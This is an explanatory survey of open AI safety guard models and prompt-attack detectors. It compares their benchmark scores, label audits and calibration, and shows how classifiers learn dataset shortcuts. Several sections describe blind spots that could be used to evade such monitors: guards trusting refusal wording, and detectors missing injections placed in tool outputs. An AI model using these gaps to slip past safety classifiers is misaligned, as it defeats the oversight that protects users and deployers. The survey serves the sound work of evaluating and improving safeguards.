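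Unsafe examples were also rarer in the two held-out datasets, but that can't explain the whole drop, because the published accuracy and F1 figures together imply that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught fewer than half of them. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma did better, scoring about 66. The Qwen guards, which lead on ToxicChat's labels as released, did worst after this extra training. Fine-tuning on other people's datasets may have weakened their ability to judge ordinary chat, or their original training data may have contained prompts much like ToxicChat's.

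## How far open guard models agree across benchmarks

Meta and Alibaba both offer their guard models as general filters for harmful prompts, yet Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard scored more than 30 points of F1 apart on the same ToxicChat prompts. One guard may be worse at recognising harm, the two may apply different policies, ToxicChat's labels may follow a third policy, or the testers may have run a guard in a way that doesn't suit it. A deployer needs to know which of these explains the gap, because the remedy could be a new guard, a new policy or just a new setting.

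### How developers build the guards

Stepanov and Smechov trace the basic design of today's guard models to Llama Guard. Meta made the first version in 2023 by fine-tuning its Llama 2 model on a curated safety dataset with six categories of harm. The guard returns "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories.

WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, returns three labels at once: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply refuses the request. Its dataset has 92,000 labelled examples from synthetic and public sources, less than a tenth as many as Qwen3Guard's. They include both plain requests and jailbreaks, and both refusals and compliant replies. Google's ShieldGemma outputs a yes or no for whether a text breaks a stated principle.

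The details in the table come from *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), and Stepanov and Smechov's survey. Sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Family | Base model | Versions and sizes | Harm categories | What the guard returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | Llama 2 at first, a pruned Llama 4 in version 4 | Versions 1 to 4, 1B to 12B | 6 in version 1, 14 in version 4 | "Safe", or "unsafe" with category codes |
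| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | Mistral 7B | 7B | 13 | Verdicts on the prompt, the reply and refusal |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B and 27B; ShieldGemma 2 adds images | 4 | Yes or no |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | Granite | 3B, 5B and 8B | Customisable | A verdict on harm, or on whether a reply fits the documents retrieved for it |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Qwen3 | 0.6B, 4B and 8B | 10 | Safe, unsafe or controversial |

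Guard models are bound to disagree on some content because their categories differ. ShieldGemma's four categories are dangerous, hateful, sexual and harassing content. A polite request for help with a fraudulent invoice falls outside them but within Llama Guard 4's category for non-violent crimes, which includes fraud. Llama Guard 4 also has a category for hate toward protected groups, but none for swearing or ordinary insults.

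### Measuring agreement

Suppose that two guards each flag 100 of 1,000 prompts, and that both flag the same 40.

| | Guard B flags | Guard B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A flags | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Guard A passes | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The two guards give the same verdict on 880 prompts, or 88%, but nearly all of this agreement is on prompts that neither guard flags. If each guard flagged 100 prompts at random, both would flag about 1% of the prompts (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass about 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on about 82% by chance.

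Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that the guards could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A deployer who replaced guard A with guard B would lose 60 of guard A's 100 flags and gain 60 new ones.

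The same 88% can also mean much closer agreement. If each guard flagged 500 of 1,000 prompts, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. Raw agreement is therefore misleading when comparing a benchmark where half the items are harmful with one where few are.

### One benchmark with 14 guards

Harsh and colleagues ran 14 open classifiers, most of them guard models, on 79,331 texts in eight categories. The 4B version of Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, 83.97%. Llama Guard 4 caught 33% of the texts labelled unsafe, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the largest model in the test, caught 25%. So Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 must have disagreed on at least half of the unsafe texts. Given the published precision and recall, the kappa between these two guards can't exceed about 0.26, however their flags overlap.

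The benchmark's labels cast doubt on Harsh and colleagues' conclusion that many widely deployed guards are dangerously reluctant to flag. For most of the benchmark, recall measures agreement with Perspective, an older toxicity classifier. About 85% of the texts come from *RealToxicityPrompts*, and Harsh and colleagues labeled each of these unsafe if the highest of its seven Perspective attribute scores was above 0.5. This rule produced all of the safe labels and 73% of the unsafe ones.

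Many of the labels also depend on the cut-off. When the team raised it from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of texts counted as unsafe fell from 90.6% to 24.5%, so about two-thirds of the benchmark has a top score between 0.3 and 0.7, a range that Jigsaw treats as uncertain in its own guidance.

The recall for separate categories, in percent, helps to show where the guards part ways.

| Guard | Suicide and self-harm | Violence | Hate speech | Harassment | Profanity | All |
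|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 97.7 | 98.0 | 89.2 | 77.8 | 76.3 | 84.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 96.0 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 73.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 96.0 | 69.7 | 65.0 | 16.5 | 14.4 | 45.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 81.5 | 80.7 | 32.8 | 18.6 | 12.1 | 33.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 61.3 | 36.5 | 34.1 | 22.9 | 8.6 | 24.9 |

All the suicide and self-harm examples come from BeaverTails, a dataset of human-labelled questions and answers, and four of these five guards caught more than 80% of them. The guards differ most on harassment and profanity, where Perspective supplied much of the labelling. Llama Guard 4 does worst on profanity, but its list of categories has no rule against swearing, so it is right to let swearing pass. This explains the result better than Harsh and colleagues' suggestion that the guard matches keywords instead of understanding meaning, since profanity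 has the plainest keywords of any category. The list does cover hate and sexual content, though, so a missing category can't explain the guard's recall of 33% on hate and 30% on sexual content.

Ranking guards by recall also favours a guard that flags many texts. A program that flagged every text would have a recall of 100% and an F1 of 71, higher than the F1 of 8 of the 14 classifiers. Qwen3Guard flagged about 46% of the texts labelled safe. For Llama Guard 4, the results table implies about 11%, but a chart in the same paper implies 27%. Qwen3Guard's lead also depends on counting its "controversial" verdict as unsafe. Counting that verdict as safe lowers its recall to 46.75%, which moves it from first place to tenth, and lowers its F1 by 14 points. On ToxicChat, the same change raises its F1.

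Qwen3Guard's result on forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT test looks more like a plain failure. The benchmark includes 154 of these requests, all on violence, sexual content, hate or harassment. Qwen3Guard caught 55% of them, and the four guards ranked just below it caught every one.

### Other benchmarks, other rankings

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, started from written policies instead of existing labels. They collected more than 150 policy documents from social media platforms, employers, regulators and professional bodies, and extracted over 1,000 rules. They then prompted language models with weak safety training to write texts that break each rule and a harmless counterpart to each text on the same topic. A guard that reacts to the topic alone will flag both.

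Scores for the 19 guards varied widely. On the three kinds of social media text, WildGuard had a recall of 85% to 88% and an F1 of 74 to 76, while the first version of MD-Judge, from OpenSafetyLab, had a recall of about 1%. But WildGuard's scores for online communities imply a precision of about 64%, so more than a third of its flags there were wrong.

The very low scores don't all have the same cause. ShieldGemma 2B scored zero on finance and law, where the rules cover topics such as money laundering, insider trading and forged evidence. None of its four categories includes these, so the zeros are mainly due to mismatched definitions. It also scored only about 5 on social media, where the rules often cover hate and harassment. Its categories do include those, so the cause must be the guard itself or how the testers ran it.

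The benchmark also shows that a newer version of a guard model can do worse than the one it replaces. From version 1 to version 4, Llama Guard's F1 on messaging platforms rose from 33 to 50, 61 and 62 (using the 8B model for version 3). But on texts that break the European Union's data protection rules, it rose from 16 to 64, then fell to 33 and 6.

For *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guards on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts. Three large language models decided most of the labels by majority vote. F1 ranged from 40 for the first Llama Guard to 91 for PolyGuard-8B, which is unrelated to Kang and colleagues' benchmark. Because 57% of the prompts are unsafe, flagging every prompt would score about 73, and six of the guards scored lower than that. The unsafe prompts come from a collection of deliberate attacks and the safe ones from ordinary chats, so a guard could separate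 many of them by style.

The next table combines several of these results with two more sets. Suleymanov and colleagues report averages over eight datasets, and Mo and colleagues measured scores on GuardZoo, their relabelled collection of nine datasets, before fine-tuning any guard on it. All figures are F1 percentages for unsafe items, and a dash means that the guard was not in the test.

| Guard | Kang and colleagues, range over 12 areas | Harsh and colleagues | Suleymanov and colleagues | Wu and colleagues, prompts | Mo and colleagues |
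|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 55–87 | 73 | 84 | 86 | – |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | – | 76 | – | 88 | 79 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14–82 | – | 70 | 73 | 70 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 5–84 | 47 | 75 | 67 | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | – | 38 | 78 | 87 | – |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0–27 | 59 | 42 | 49 | 75 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 2–51 | – | 15 | 60 | 76 |

Part of the ranking is stable. WildGuard outscores Llama Guard 4 in every study that tested both, and in 11 of Kang and colleagues' 12 areas. Other guards' scores differ by 40 points or more between studies, which is too much to attribute to the difficulty of the texts.

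### When the set-up is at fault

ShieldGemma 9B is the clearest case of disagreement. Its F1 was 15 in Suleymanov and colleagues' tests and 76 in Mo and colleagues', although both drew on BeaverTails and on WildGuard's data. The high score is no better evidence of skill than the low one. Mo and colleagues also report an accuracy of 64%, which, combined with the F1 of 76, implies that safe texts the guard let through made up only 7.5% of the test. At least a third of the items must have been safe, so the guard flagged roughly four-fifths or more of them. In Suleymanov and colleagues' tests, it caught only about 10% of the unsafe items.

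ShieldGemma flagged nearly everything in one evaluation and nearly nothing in another, probably because the teams prompted it differently or converted its answers into verdicts differently. Suleymanov and colleagues put all four of its principles into a single prompt. In their tests the 9B model did much worse than the 2B model, but in tests by Kang and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, the 9B model did better. A deployer can learn little from either extreme about what ShieldGemma can do when it is set up well.

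The results for gpt-oss-safeguard raise a similar doubt. It applies whatever policy the deployer writes into its prompt, so its score depends on that policy. Suleymanov and colleagues gave it a detailed policy in OpenAI's prompt structure, and it averaged 78. In Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, it missed almost two-thirds of the violent texts. A guard that reaches 87 on Wu and colleagues' prompts should recognise violence, so the policy or format in Harsh and colleagues' test probably explains much of the low figure.

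Results from Suleymanov and colleagues also show how much the prompt and threshold matter. They used one general-purpose model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, as a judge in several ways. Its average F1 was 43 when they asked it to rate replies from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as unsafe, and 84 when they asked it to explain its reasons before giving a score.

Guards' scores also depend on the kind of text they classify. Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, and Wu and colleagues tested guards on prompts, reasoning and final replies. Fourteen of the 18 guards did best on prompts. WildGuard, which was trained on prompts and replies, scored 86 on prompts, 70 on final replies and 60 on reasoning.

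Agreement on a verdict may not mean agreement on the reason for it. Wu and colleagues asked the guards to quote the words that justified each verdict. The best guard at this task, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, had an F1 of 88 for its verdicts on prompts, but its quotations scored below 12 for overlap with the annotators' evidence. The task may have been unfamiliar to guards trained to give only a verdict.

Set-up and definitions don't fully explain why guards' results differ. Suleymanov and colleagues also tested guards on replies to nine kinds of prompt, most of them jailbreak attacks. Three people labelled the replies under a policy from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79. The policy's categories closely resemble Llama Guard 4's own, so mismatched definitions are unlikely to explain its errors here. Llama Guard 4 missed 21% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged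 17% of the harmless ones. WildGuard missed 6% and wrongly flagged 15%. WildGuard was the better guard on these replies, and because it made fewer errors of both kinds, a lower threshold alone can't explain its lead.

### What relabelling changes

Suleymanov and colleagues relabelled parts of existing benchmarks with the help of their own system, CourtGuard. One language model argues that a reply breaks a policy and another defends the reply, both citing passages retrieved from the MLCommons and OpenAI policies. A third model then scores the threat. Where CourtGuard's verdict contradicted a dataset's label, three people reviewed the case and changed the label only if all three agreed with CourtGuard.

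They changed 14.67% of the labels in their sample of BeaverTails and 14.44% in their sample of ToxicChat. The table shows the percentage of each guard's verdicts that differed from the labels before and after these changes.

| Guard | BeaverTails, before | BeaverTails, after | ToxicChat, before | ToxicChat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 20 | 11 | 34 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43 | 29 | 34 | 22 |
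| Llama Guard 4 | 50 | 37 | 31 | 23 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47 | 35 | 39 | 30 |

On the two datasets that the audit changed most, roughly a quarter to just under half of each guard's apparent errors disappeared without any change to the guard. Averaged over all eight datasets, Llama Guard 4's error rate fell only from 23% to 19%, and WildGuard's from 14% to 10%.

ShieldGemma 9B, which flagged hardly anything in these tests, gained 15 points of accuracy on BeaverTails after the audit changed some labels. That could only happen if nearly all the changed labels went from unsafe to safe, even though the paper describes the audit as a review of texts that CourtGuard had flagged. So the original BeaverTails labels appear to be stricter than the MLCommons and OpenAI policies, and some apparent misses were the result of a guard following a milder policy. The scores also imply that more than nine in ten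 items in the BeaverTails sample were originally labeled unsafe, so a program that flagged everything would have beaten every system in the comparison, including CourtGuard.

The audit probably also changed what ToxicChat's labels describe. Lin and colleagues labelled users' prompts, but Suleymanov and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard a policy of judging the reply and using the prompt only as context. If a user asks for something harmful and the chatbot refuses, the item is toxic in ToxicChat but safe under that policy. Suleymanov and colleagues say that the labels they changed were not necessarily mistakes.

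The audit is biased towards CourtGuard. People reviewed only the cases where CourtGuard disagreed with the label, and they read its reasoning as they did so. Every change therefore moved a label towards CourtGuard's verdict, which improves the scores of CourtGuard and of any guard that tends to agree with it. Nobody checked the labels CourtGuard agreed with, and some of those might also have been wrong under the policies.

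Mo and colleagues avoided this problem by relabelling every item in GuardZoo. They merged the source datasets' categories into 15, combining hate speech with discrimination, for example. Three language models labelled the 32,460 items and agreed on 20,133. People labelled the other 38%, which is a large share given that the models all used the same written categories. But the models had to agree on the exact categories as well as on whether an item was unsafe, and 35% of the unsafe items belong to more than one category. Mo and colleagues don't report how many original labels changed, so GuardZoo can't confirm CourtGuard's figure of about 14%.

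In their training experiment, eight guards from the Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma families had F1 scores ranging from 25 to 80 before fine-tuning on GuardZoo. After fine-tuning on the same labelled examples, all eight scored between 90 and 91, including one with 0.6 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Most of the original spread evidently came from what the developers had taught the guards to flag and how the guards expressed it, and little came from the ability of the underlying models.

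This result probably overstates the role of definitions, because fine-tuning also taught the guards the answer format, a suitable threshold and any quirks of the source datasets. The guards' scores diverged again on the two datasets left out of the training, so a shared policy made their scores similar only on familiar kinds of text.

### How far to trust a guard's confidence

A fair comparison of two guards would set each one's threshold to give the same false positive rate, say 5%, and then compare recall. That requires scores, but most of these results use only yes-or-no verdicts. Kang and colleagues report that several commercial services return no score. For open guards, testers can derive one from the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe" rather than "safe", but Kang and colleagues saw no clear evidence that these probabilities are calibrated.

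A calibrated guard is right as often as its confidence implies. Expected calibration error measures how far a guard departs from this. Testers group the guard's verdicts by confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a guard gives 800 verdicts with an average confidence of 98%, of which 90% are correct, and 200 with an average confidence of 60%, of which 55% are correct. The gaps are 8 and 5 points, so the expected calibration error is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4 points.

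Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined nine guard models on 12 benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They found that the guards' confidence tended to be higher than their accuracy. Calibration was notably poor on jailbreak attacks, and when the guards classified replies, it also varied with the language model that wrote them.

Overconfidence matters most to a deployer who sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. If a guard is 98% confident in many of its wrong verdicts, few of those verdicts will reach a reviewer. One remedy Liu and colleagues tested is temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant fitted on labelled examples. With a constant of 2, a confidence of 98% becomes 87.5%. Scaling doesn't change the order of the scores or any verdict at a threshold of 50%. It can therefore improve the choice of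 cases for review, but it can't make the guard better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones.

Calibration also depends on whose labels count as correct. In Suleymanov and colleagues' BeaverTails sample, the audit lowered the share of items labeled unsafe by about 15 percentage points. A guard whose scores matched the original labels perfectly would overstate the chance of harm by that much, on average, when measured against the audited labels.

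## Safety classifiers that recognise the dataset instead of the harm

The guards that Mo and colleagues fine-tuned did much worse on datasets they were not trained on. This can happen when a classifier learns to recognise which dataset a text came from. Developers often build training data by combining existing datasets, many of which contain only harmful texts or only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also predicts the label. The known shortcuts in toxicity classifiers were mostly single words, such as "gay" or "football". In safety classifiers, the shortcut can be anything that the texts in one dataset share, including their layout and length.

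### An invented case

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 harmless office emails and 1,000 harmful chatbot prompts. Every email has a greeting and a signature, and none of the prompts does. Harm is hard to recognise from content, so the best rule based on content gets perhaps 95% of the training texts right. A rule that labels texts with a greeting and a signature as safe, and all others as harmful, gets every text right, so the classifier learns to rely on that rule.

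The developer checks the result with five-fold cross-validation, splitting the 2,000 texts at random into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. Every part contains both emails and prompts, so the email rule scores 100% all five times. Then an employee writes, "Hi Priya, please send me the home address of the woman who complained about me. I want to scare her into dropping it. Best wishes, Tom." The classifier passes this message but flags "How long should I boil an egg?"

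A third dataset of 200 harmful emails would expose the rule only if the developer kept all 200 out of training, in which case the classifier would catch none of them. In ordinary cross-validation, about 160 of the emails would be in the training data each time, and the classifier could learn whatever they have in common.

*SafeThinker* (2026) describes a safety classifier trained on 4,950 harmful requests from one dataset and 6,000 harmless texts from two others. The classifier could have learned to recognise the dataset instead of the harm, though it may not have done so. Such shortcuts may be even easier to learn from public collections of prompt attacks. According to *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), these collections repeat outdated templates and pair them with harmless prompts as simple as a short greeting, so a classifier can score well by looking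 for a few keywords.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In a leave-one-dataset-out test, a researcher trains a classifier on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied this test to classifiers that detect malicious prompts. The 18 public datasets used contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include jailbreaks, requests for harmful content, attempts to extract secrets such as passwords, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider plants in material a language model will read, such as an email or web page. Fomin merged two similar password datasets, which left 17 to hold out in turn. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones.

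The main classifiers were linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each of a language model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Fomin ran every prompt through Llama-3.1-8B and used the 4,096 activations of its last layer at the end of the user's message. The probe's AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test, so the chance that it would rank a random harmless prompt above a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

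Fomin repeated the comparison with Gemma-3-27B and two sizes of Qwen-3.5. Every model had an AUC above 0.99 in cross-validation, and the drop ranged from 8.0 points for Gemma to 16.5 for the smaller Qwen model. Larger models lost less, but the two smaller models are both Qwen models, so size may not be the reason.

Six of the datasets have official test splits. For these, Fomin could compare the Llama probe's accuracy on new samples from a dataset it was trained on with its accuracy when that dataset was left out of training. The two accuracies were measured on somewhat different samples.

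| Dataset | Content | Malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and injections | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Office emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Injections | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Injections | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

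The Enron dataset resembles the invented case. The probe wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of new Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17% when it included none. A plausible reason is that the probe had learned to treat an email format as a sign of attack, because two of the datasets still in training, LLMail and BIPIA, contain emails with planted instructions and are almost entirely malicious. Fomin did not test this explanation.

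The loss on Jayavibhav needs another explanation, because half its prompts are malicious and recognising the dataset therefore gives no clue to the label. The probe may have learned patterns that separate malicious from benign prompts only in this dataset, or its makers may have defined "malicious" differently from those of the other datasets. The test cannot distinguish these explanations because Fomin kept each dataset's own labels.

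### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to look for shortcuts inside the probes. This second model rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers called features, nearly all of which are zero for any one text. A raw activation usually mixes several ideas, but researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a single recognisable one, such as role-play or email formatting.

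Fomin trained a linear classifier on these features and measured how much the weight of each one depended on any single dataset. If *w* is a feature's weight with all the datasets in training and *w*(without *i*) is its weight when dataset *i* is left out, then

retention = the smallest value, over all datasets *i*, of *w*(without *i*) ÷ *w*

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with every dataset present, 1.8 without dataset A and 0.4 without dataset B. The ratios are 0.9 and 0.2, so its retention is the lower one, 0.2. Most of the feature's apparent value came from dataset B. A negative retention means the feature switches from suggesting malice to suggesting safety, or the reverse, when one dataset is removed.

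Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama classifier were shortcuts (28%), as were 22 of the top 50 in the Gemma classifier (44%). The Llama share depends heavily on the cut-off, falling to 14% at 0.3 and rising to 56% at 0.7.

Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active about as often on harmless prompts as on malicious ones. The other six separated the two labels well, so a developer who checked only how often each feature was active under each label would have trusted them. One of the six kept 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the Jayavibhav dataset.

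A feature can have low retention without being spurious. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password-extraction prompts, so a feature that correctly detected requests for a password would lose most of its weight without Mosscap and count as a shortcut. Mosscap accounts for six of the shortcut features, more than any other dataset that Fomin lists. Fomin also trained a separate classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing. That result calls for the same caution, because when datasets specialise in different harms, the kind of harm is a good clue to the dataset.

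Removing the 14 shortcuts also lowered the average AUC on datasets with both labels only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Seven standard remedies also did little. They included giving small datasets more weight and training the classifier so that a rival model could not tell the datasets apart. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. The worst result came from deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This raised accuracy on one injection dataset by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34, while deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing. So some of what identifies a dataset also helps to detect malicious prompts, as expected if datasets differ in the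 harms they contain. Fomin did only limited tuning of these remedies, and a better version of one of them might do more.

### Missing datasets and missing harms

Leaving out a dataset may remove a whole kind of harm from the training data, as it does with Mosscap. A low score then shows only that the classifier had no examples of that harm to learn from. For the other kinds of harm, Fomin ran a second test that left out every dataset in a category at once.

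| Category | Accuracy with one dataset left out | Accuracy with the whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injections hidden in other material | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The objection has force for plain harmful requests, where a second dataset of the same kind added 26 points. For jailbreaks and hidden injections, related datasets added only about one point, so the probe learned very little from one jailbreak dataset that helped it with another. Either it had learned to recognise the datasets more than the harm, or the texts labelled "jailbreak" have too little in common for a linear probe to find.

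The study has other limitations. It is a workshop paper, and Fomin works at Zenity, a security company that benefits from showing that existing detectors fall short. But the central result lowers the score of Fomin's own classifier, and the code is public. A linear probe is also much simpler than a fine-tuned guard. On plain harmful requests, Llama Guard 3 caught 97% with a false positive rate of 3%, while the probe caught 64% at the same false positive rate.

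### The same test on other probes

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) independently reports a similar failure. As in the invented case, each training set combined one harmless dataset with one malicious one. Probes on seven language models were at least 98.8% accurate on new samples from the same pair of datasets. They caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two malicious datasets they had not been trained on, AdvBench and HarmBench. Fomin's probe, trained on many more sources, caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench when each was left out of its training data. The two teams trained their probes differently, but the comparison suggests that a greater variety of sources helps.

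Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite malicious prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged at least 63% of the rewritten prompts. When GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in performance on a new dataset, because the rewritten prompts keep the form of the training data and remove only the harm. A simple model that counted words and short phrases was also nearly as accurate as the probes on familiar data, which shows how easily the datasets can be told apart but not how the probes did it.

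*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) extended the leave-one-dataset-out test to 29 datasets and five probe designs, all on Llama-3.1-8B. All three researchers work at Zenity, so this is not an independent check. The linear probe's AUC was 0.998 in cross-validation. With each dataset left out in turn, the five designs had average AUCs between 0.81 and 0.92 on the seven datasets that contain both labels. All five flagged at least 97% of the harmless conversations in APIGen-MT, a dataset of multi-turn exchanges with software tools. On a different set of harmless tool requests, the linear probe flagged 93% and two of the more complex designs flagged fewer than 1%, so the probe's design can greatly change the false-positive rate on a particular dataset.

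Fomin's figure of 0.912 pools the scores from all the held-out datasets. Each dataset's scores come from a separately trained classifier, and if one classifier generally gives lower scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even when each ranks its own prompts well. For one of the five designs that David and colleagues tested, the average AUC within datasets was 0.844 and the pooled AUC was 0.747. Some of Fomin's 8.4-point drop could therefore be due to differences in the scale of the scores. These differences would still matter to a deployer, who has to use a single threshold for prompts from every source. In Fomin's test, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, depending on the dataset.

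Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, got a different result from Fomin on missing harms. They tested a very simple probe, built from about ten pairs of examples per dataset, on eleven datasets, some about general safety and the rest about compliance with regulations. Its average AUC was 0.849 when the examples came from the dataset under test and 0.728 when they came from the other ten. A word-counting model also averaged 0.728 on datasets it had not seen. But when the team left out all the safety datasets or all the compliance datasets, the AUC on the missing family was close to chance, at 0.55 in one case and 0.48 in the other. Safety and compliance differ more than Fomin's categories do, which may explain why leaving out a family reduced performance so much more here.

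### Fine-tuned detectors and guards

Running the full test on a guard model would mean fine-tuning it again for every dataset left out, which is expensive. Most researchers instead test finished classifiers on data they believe is new. These results are harder to interpret because developers seldom publish all their training data.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen prompt injection detectors, most of them small fine-tuned language models, on material that an AI agent receives from its software tools. Each detector's threshold allowed a false positive rate of 1%. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, where the injections sit in the output of tools such as calendars and banking software. The detectors' ranking on one benchmark had almost no relation to their ranking on the other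 (a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 would mean the same order). Liu could check the training data in two cases.

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in a third benchmark, τ-bench, but as short standalone prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that were in its training data and 55.8% of those that were not, so training on an attack's text did not help when the surrounding material looked different. A detector from Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the benchmarks, but its developers had trained it on inputs that resemble an agent's. It caught 82% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, but only 38% in BIPIA.

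This fits the idea that a detector works best on inputs that have the same form as its training data. However, Liu had training data for only two of the fifteen detectors, and the searches would have found only verbatim copies. The results also suggest that it would help to train a classifier on texts with the same form as those it will have to classify. That is easier for the maker of an agent with a fixed set of tools than for the operator of a public chatbot.

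The causes of other large drops are less clear. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a ProtectAI detector had a perfect F1 on a test set that overlaps with public data but an F1 of 0 on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, and attributes the collapse to memorisation. But JBB-Behaviors consists of plainly worded requests, and ProtectAI built its detector to find injections. In Fomin's tests, the same detector caught none of the plain harmful requests and 74% of the jailbreaks. A mismatch between what the detector was built to find and what the test set counts as harmful explains the zero at least as well as memorisation does. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard fell from 91% on public benchmarks to 34% on new prompts. That drop could also come from overfitting, different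 labels or harder prompts.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) gives more direct evidence of a shortcut in guard models. Developers often train guards on replies generated by safety-trained language models, and a guard can then learn to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign that a reply is safe, whatever else the reply contains. The study tested nine guards from six families and found the shortcut in most of them, to very different degrees. Within a family, smaller guards generally relied on it more. Two guards trained on the Aegis 2 dataset or on data derived from it were much less affected, which suggests that the shortcut comes from the training data.

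*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) ran a related test, leaving each of four families of attack out of training in turn. Its detector, AdvGuard, caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false positives. All the attacks aimed to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions, so they may have had more in common than Fomin's datasets did. The researchers also divided the harmless prompts at random, so prompts from the same sources appeared in both training and test. A detector that had only learned to recognise those sources, and flagged everything else, would have scored just as well.

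## Classifiers that read the policy as part of their input

Most classifiers have to infer the policy from labelled examples, so a deployer with a different definition has to collect new labels and retrain. The main response to this problem is to give the classifier the written policy along with the text it has to classify, so that a new definition requires only a new document. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents an open model of this kind, in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters.

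### From policy to verdict

Suppose a video game forum bans advice on cheating, and its moderators write a policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that a policy have four parts: an instruction that specifies the form of the answer, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rule, and four to six short examples near the boundary. The moderators' policy defines cheating as using outside software and allows players to exploit bugs in the game itself.

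Someone then posts, "On level 3 you can shoot through the left wall." The forum's software sends the model the policy as its instructions and the post as the text to classify. The model writes its reasoning, in which it should find the relevant rule and compare the post with it. It then returns a verdict in the form the policy specifies, such as 0 for allowed or 1 for a violation, with the number of the broken rule if the deployer wants it. The post describes a bug, so the correct answer is 0. If the moderators later ban bug exploits, they change one sentence in the policy and the correct answer becomes 1.

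Llama Guard 4 has no category for cheating at games. A deployer can exclude a category from Llama Guard's list, but Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* that structural changes to the list require retraining.
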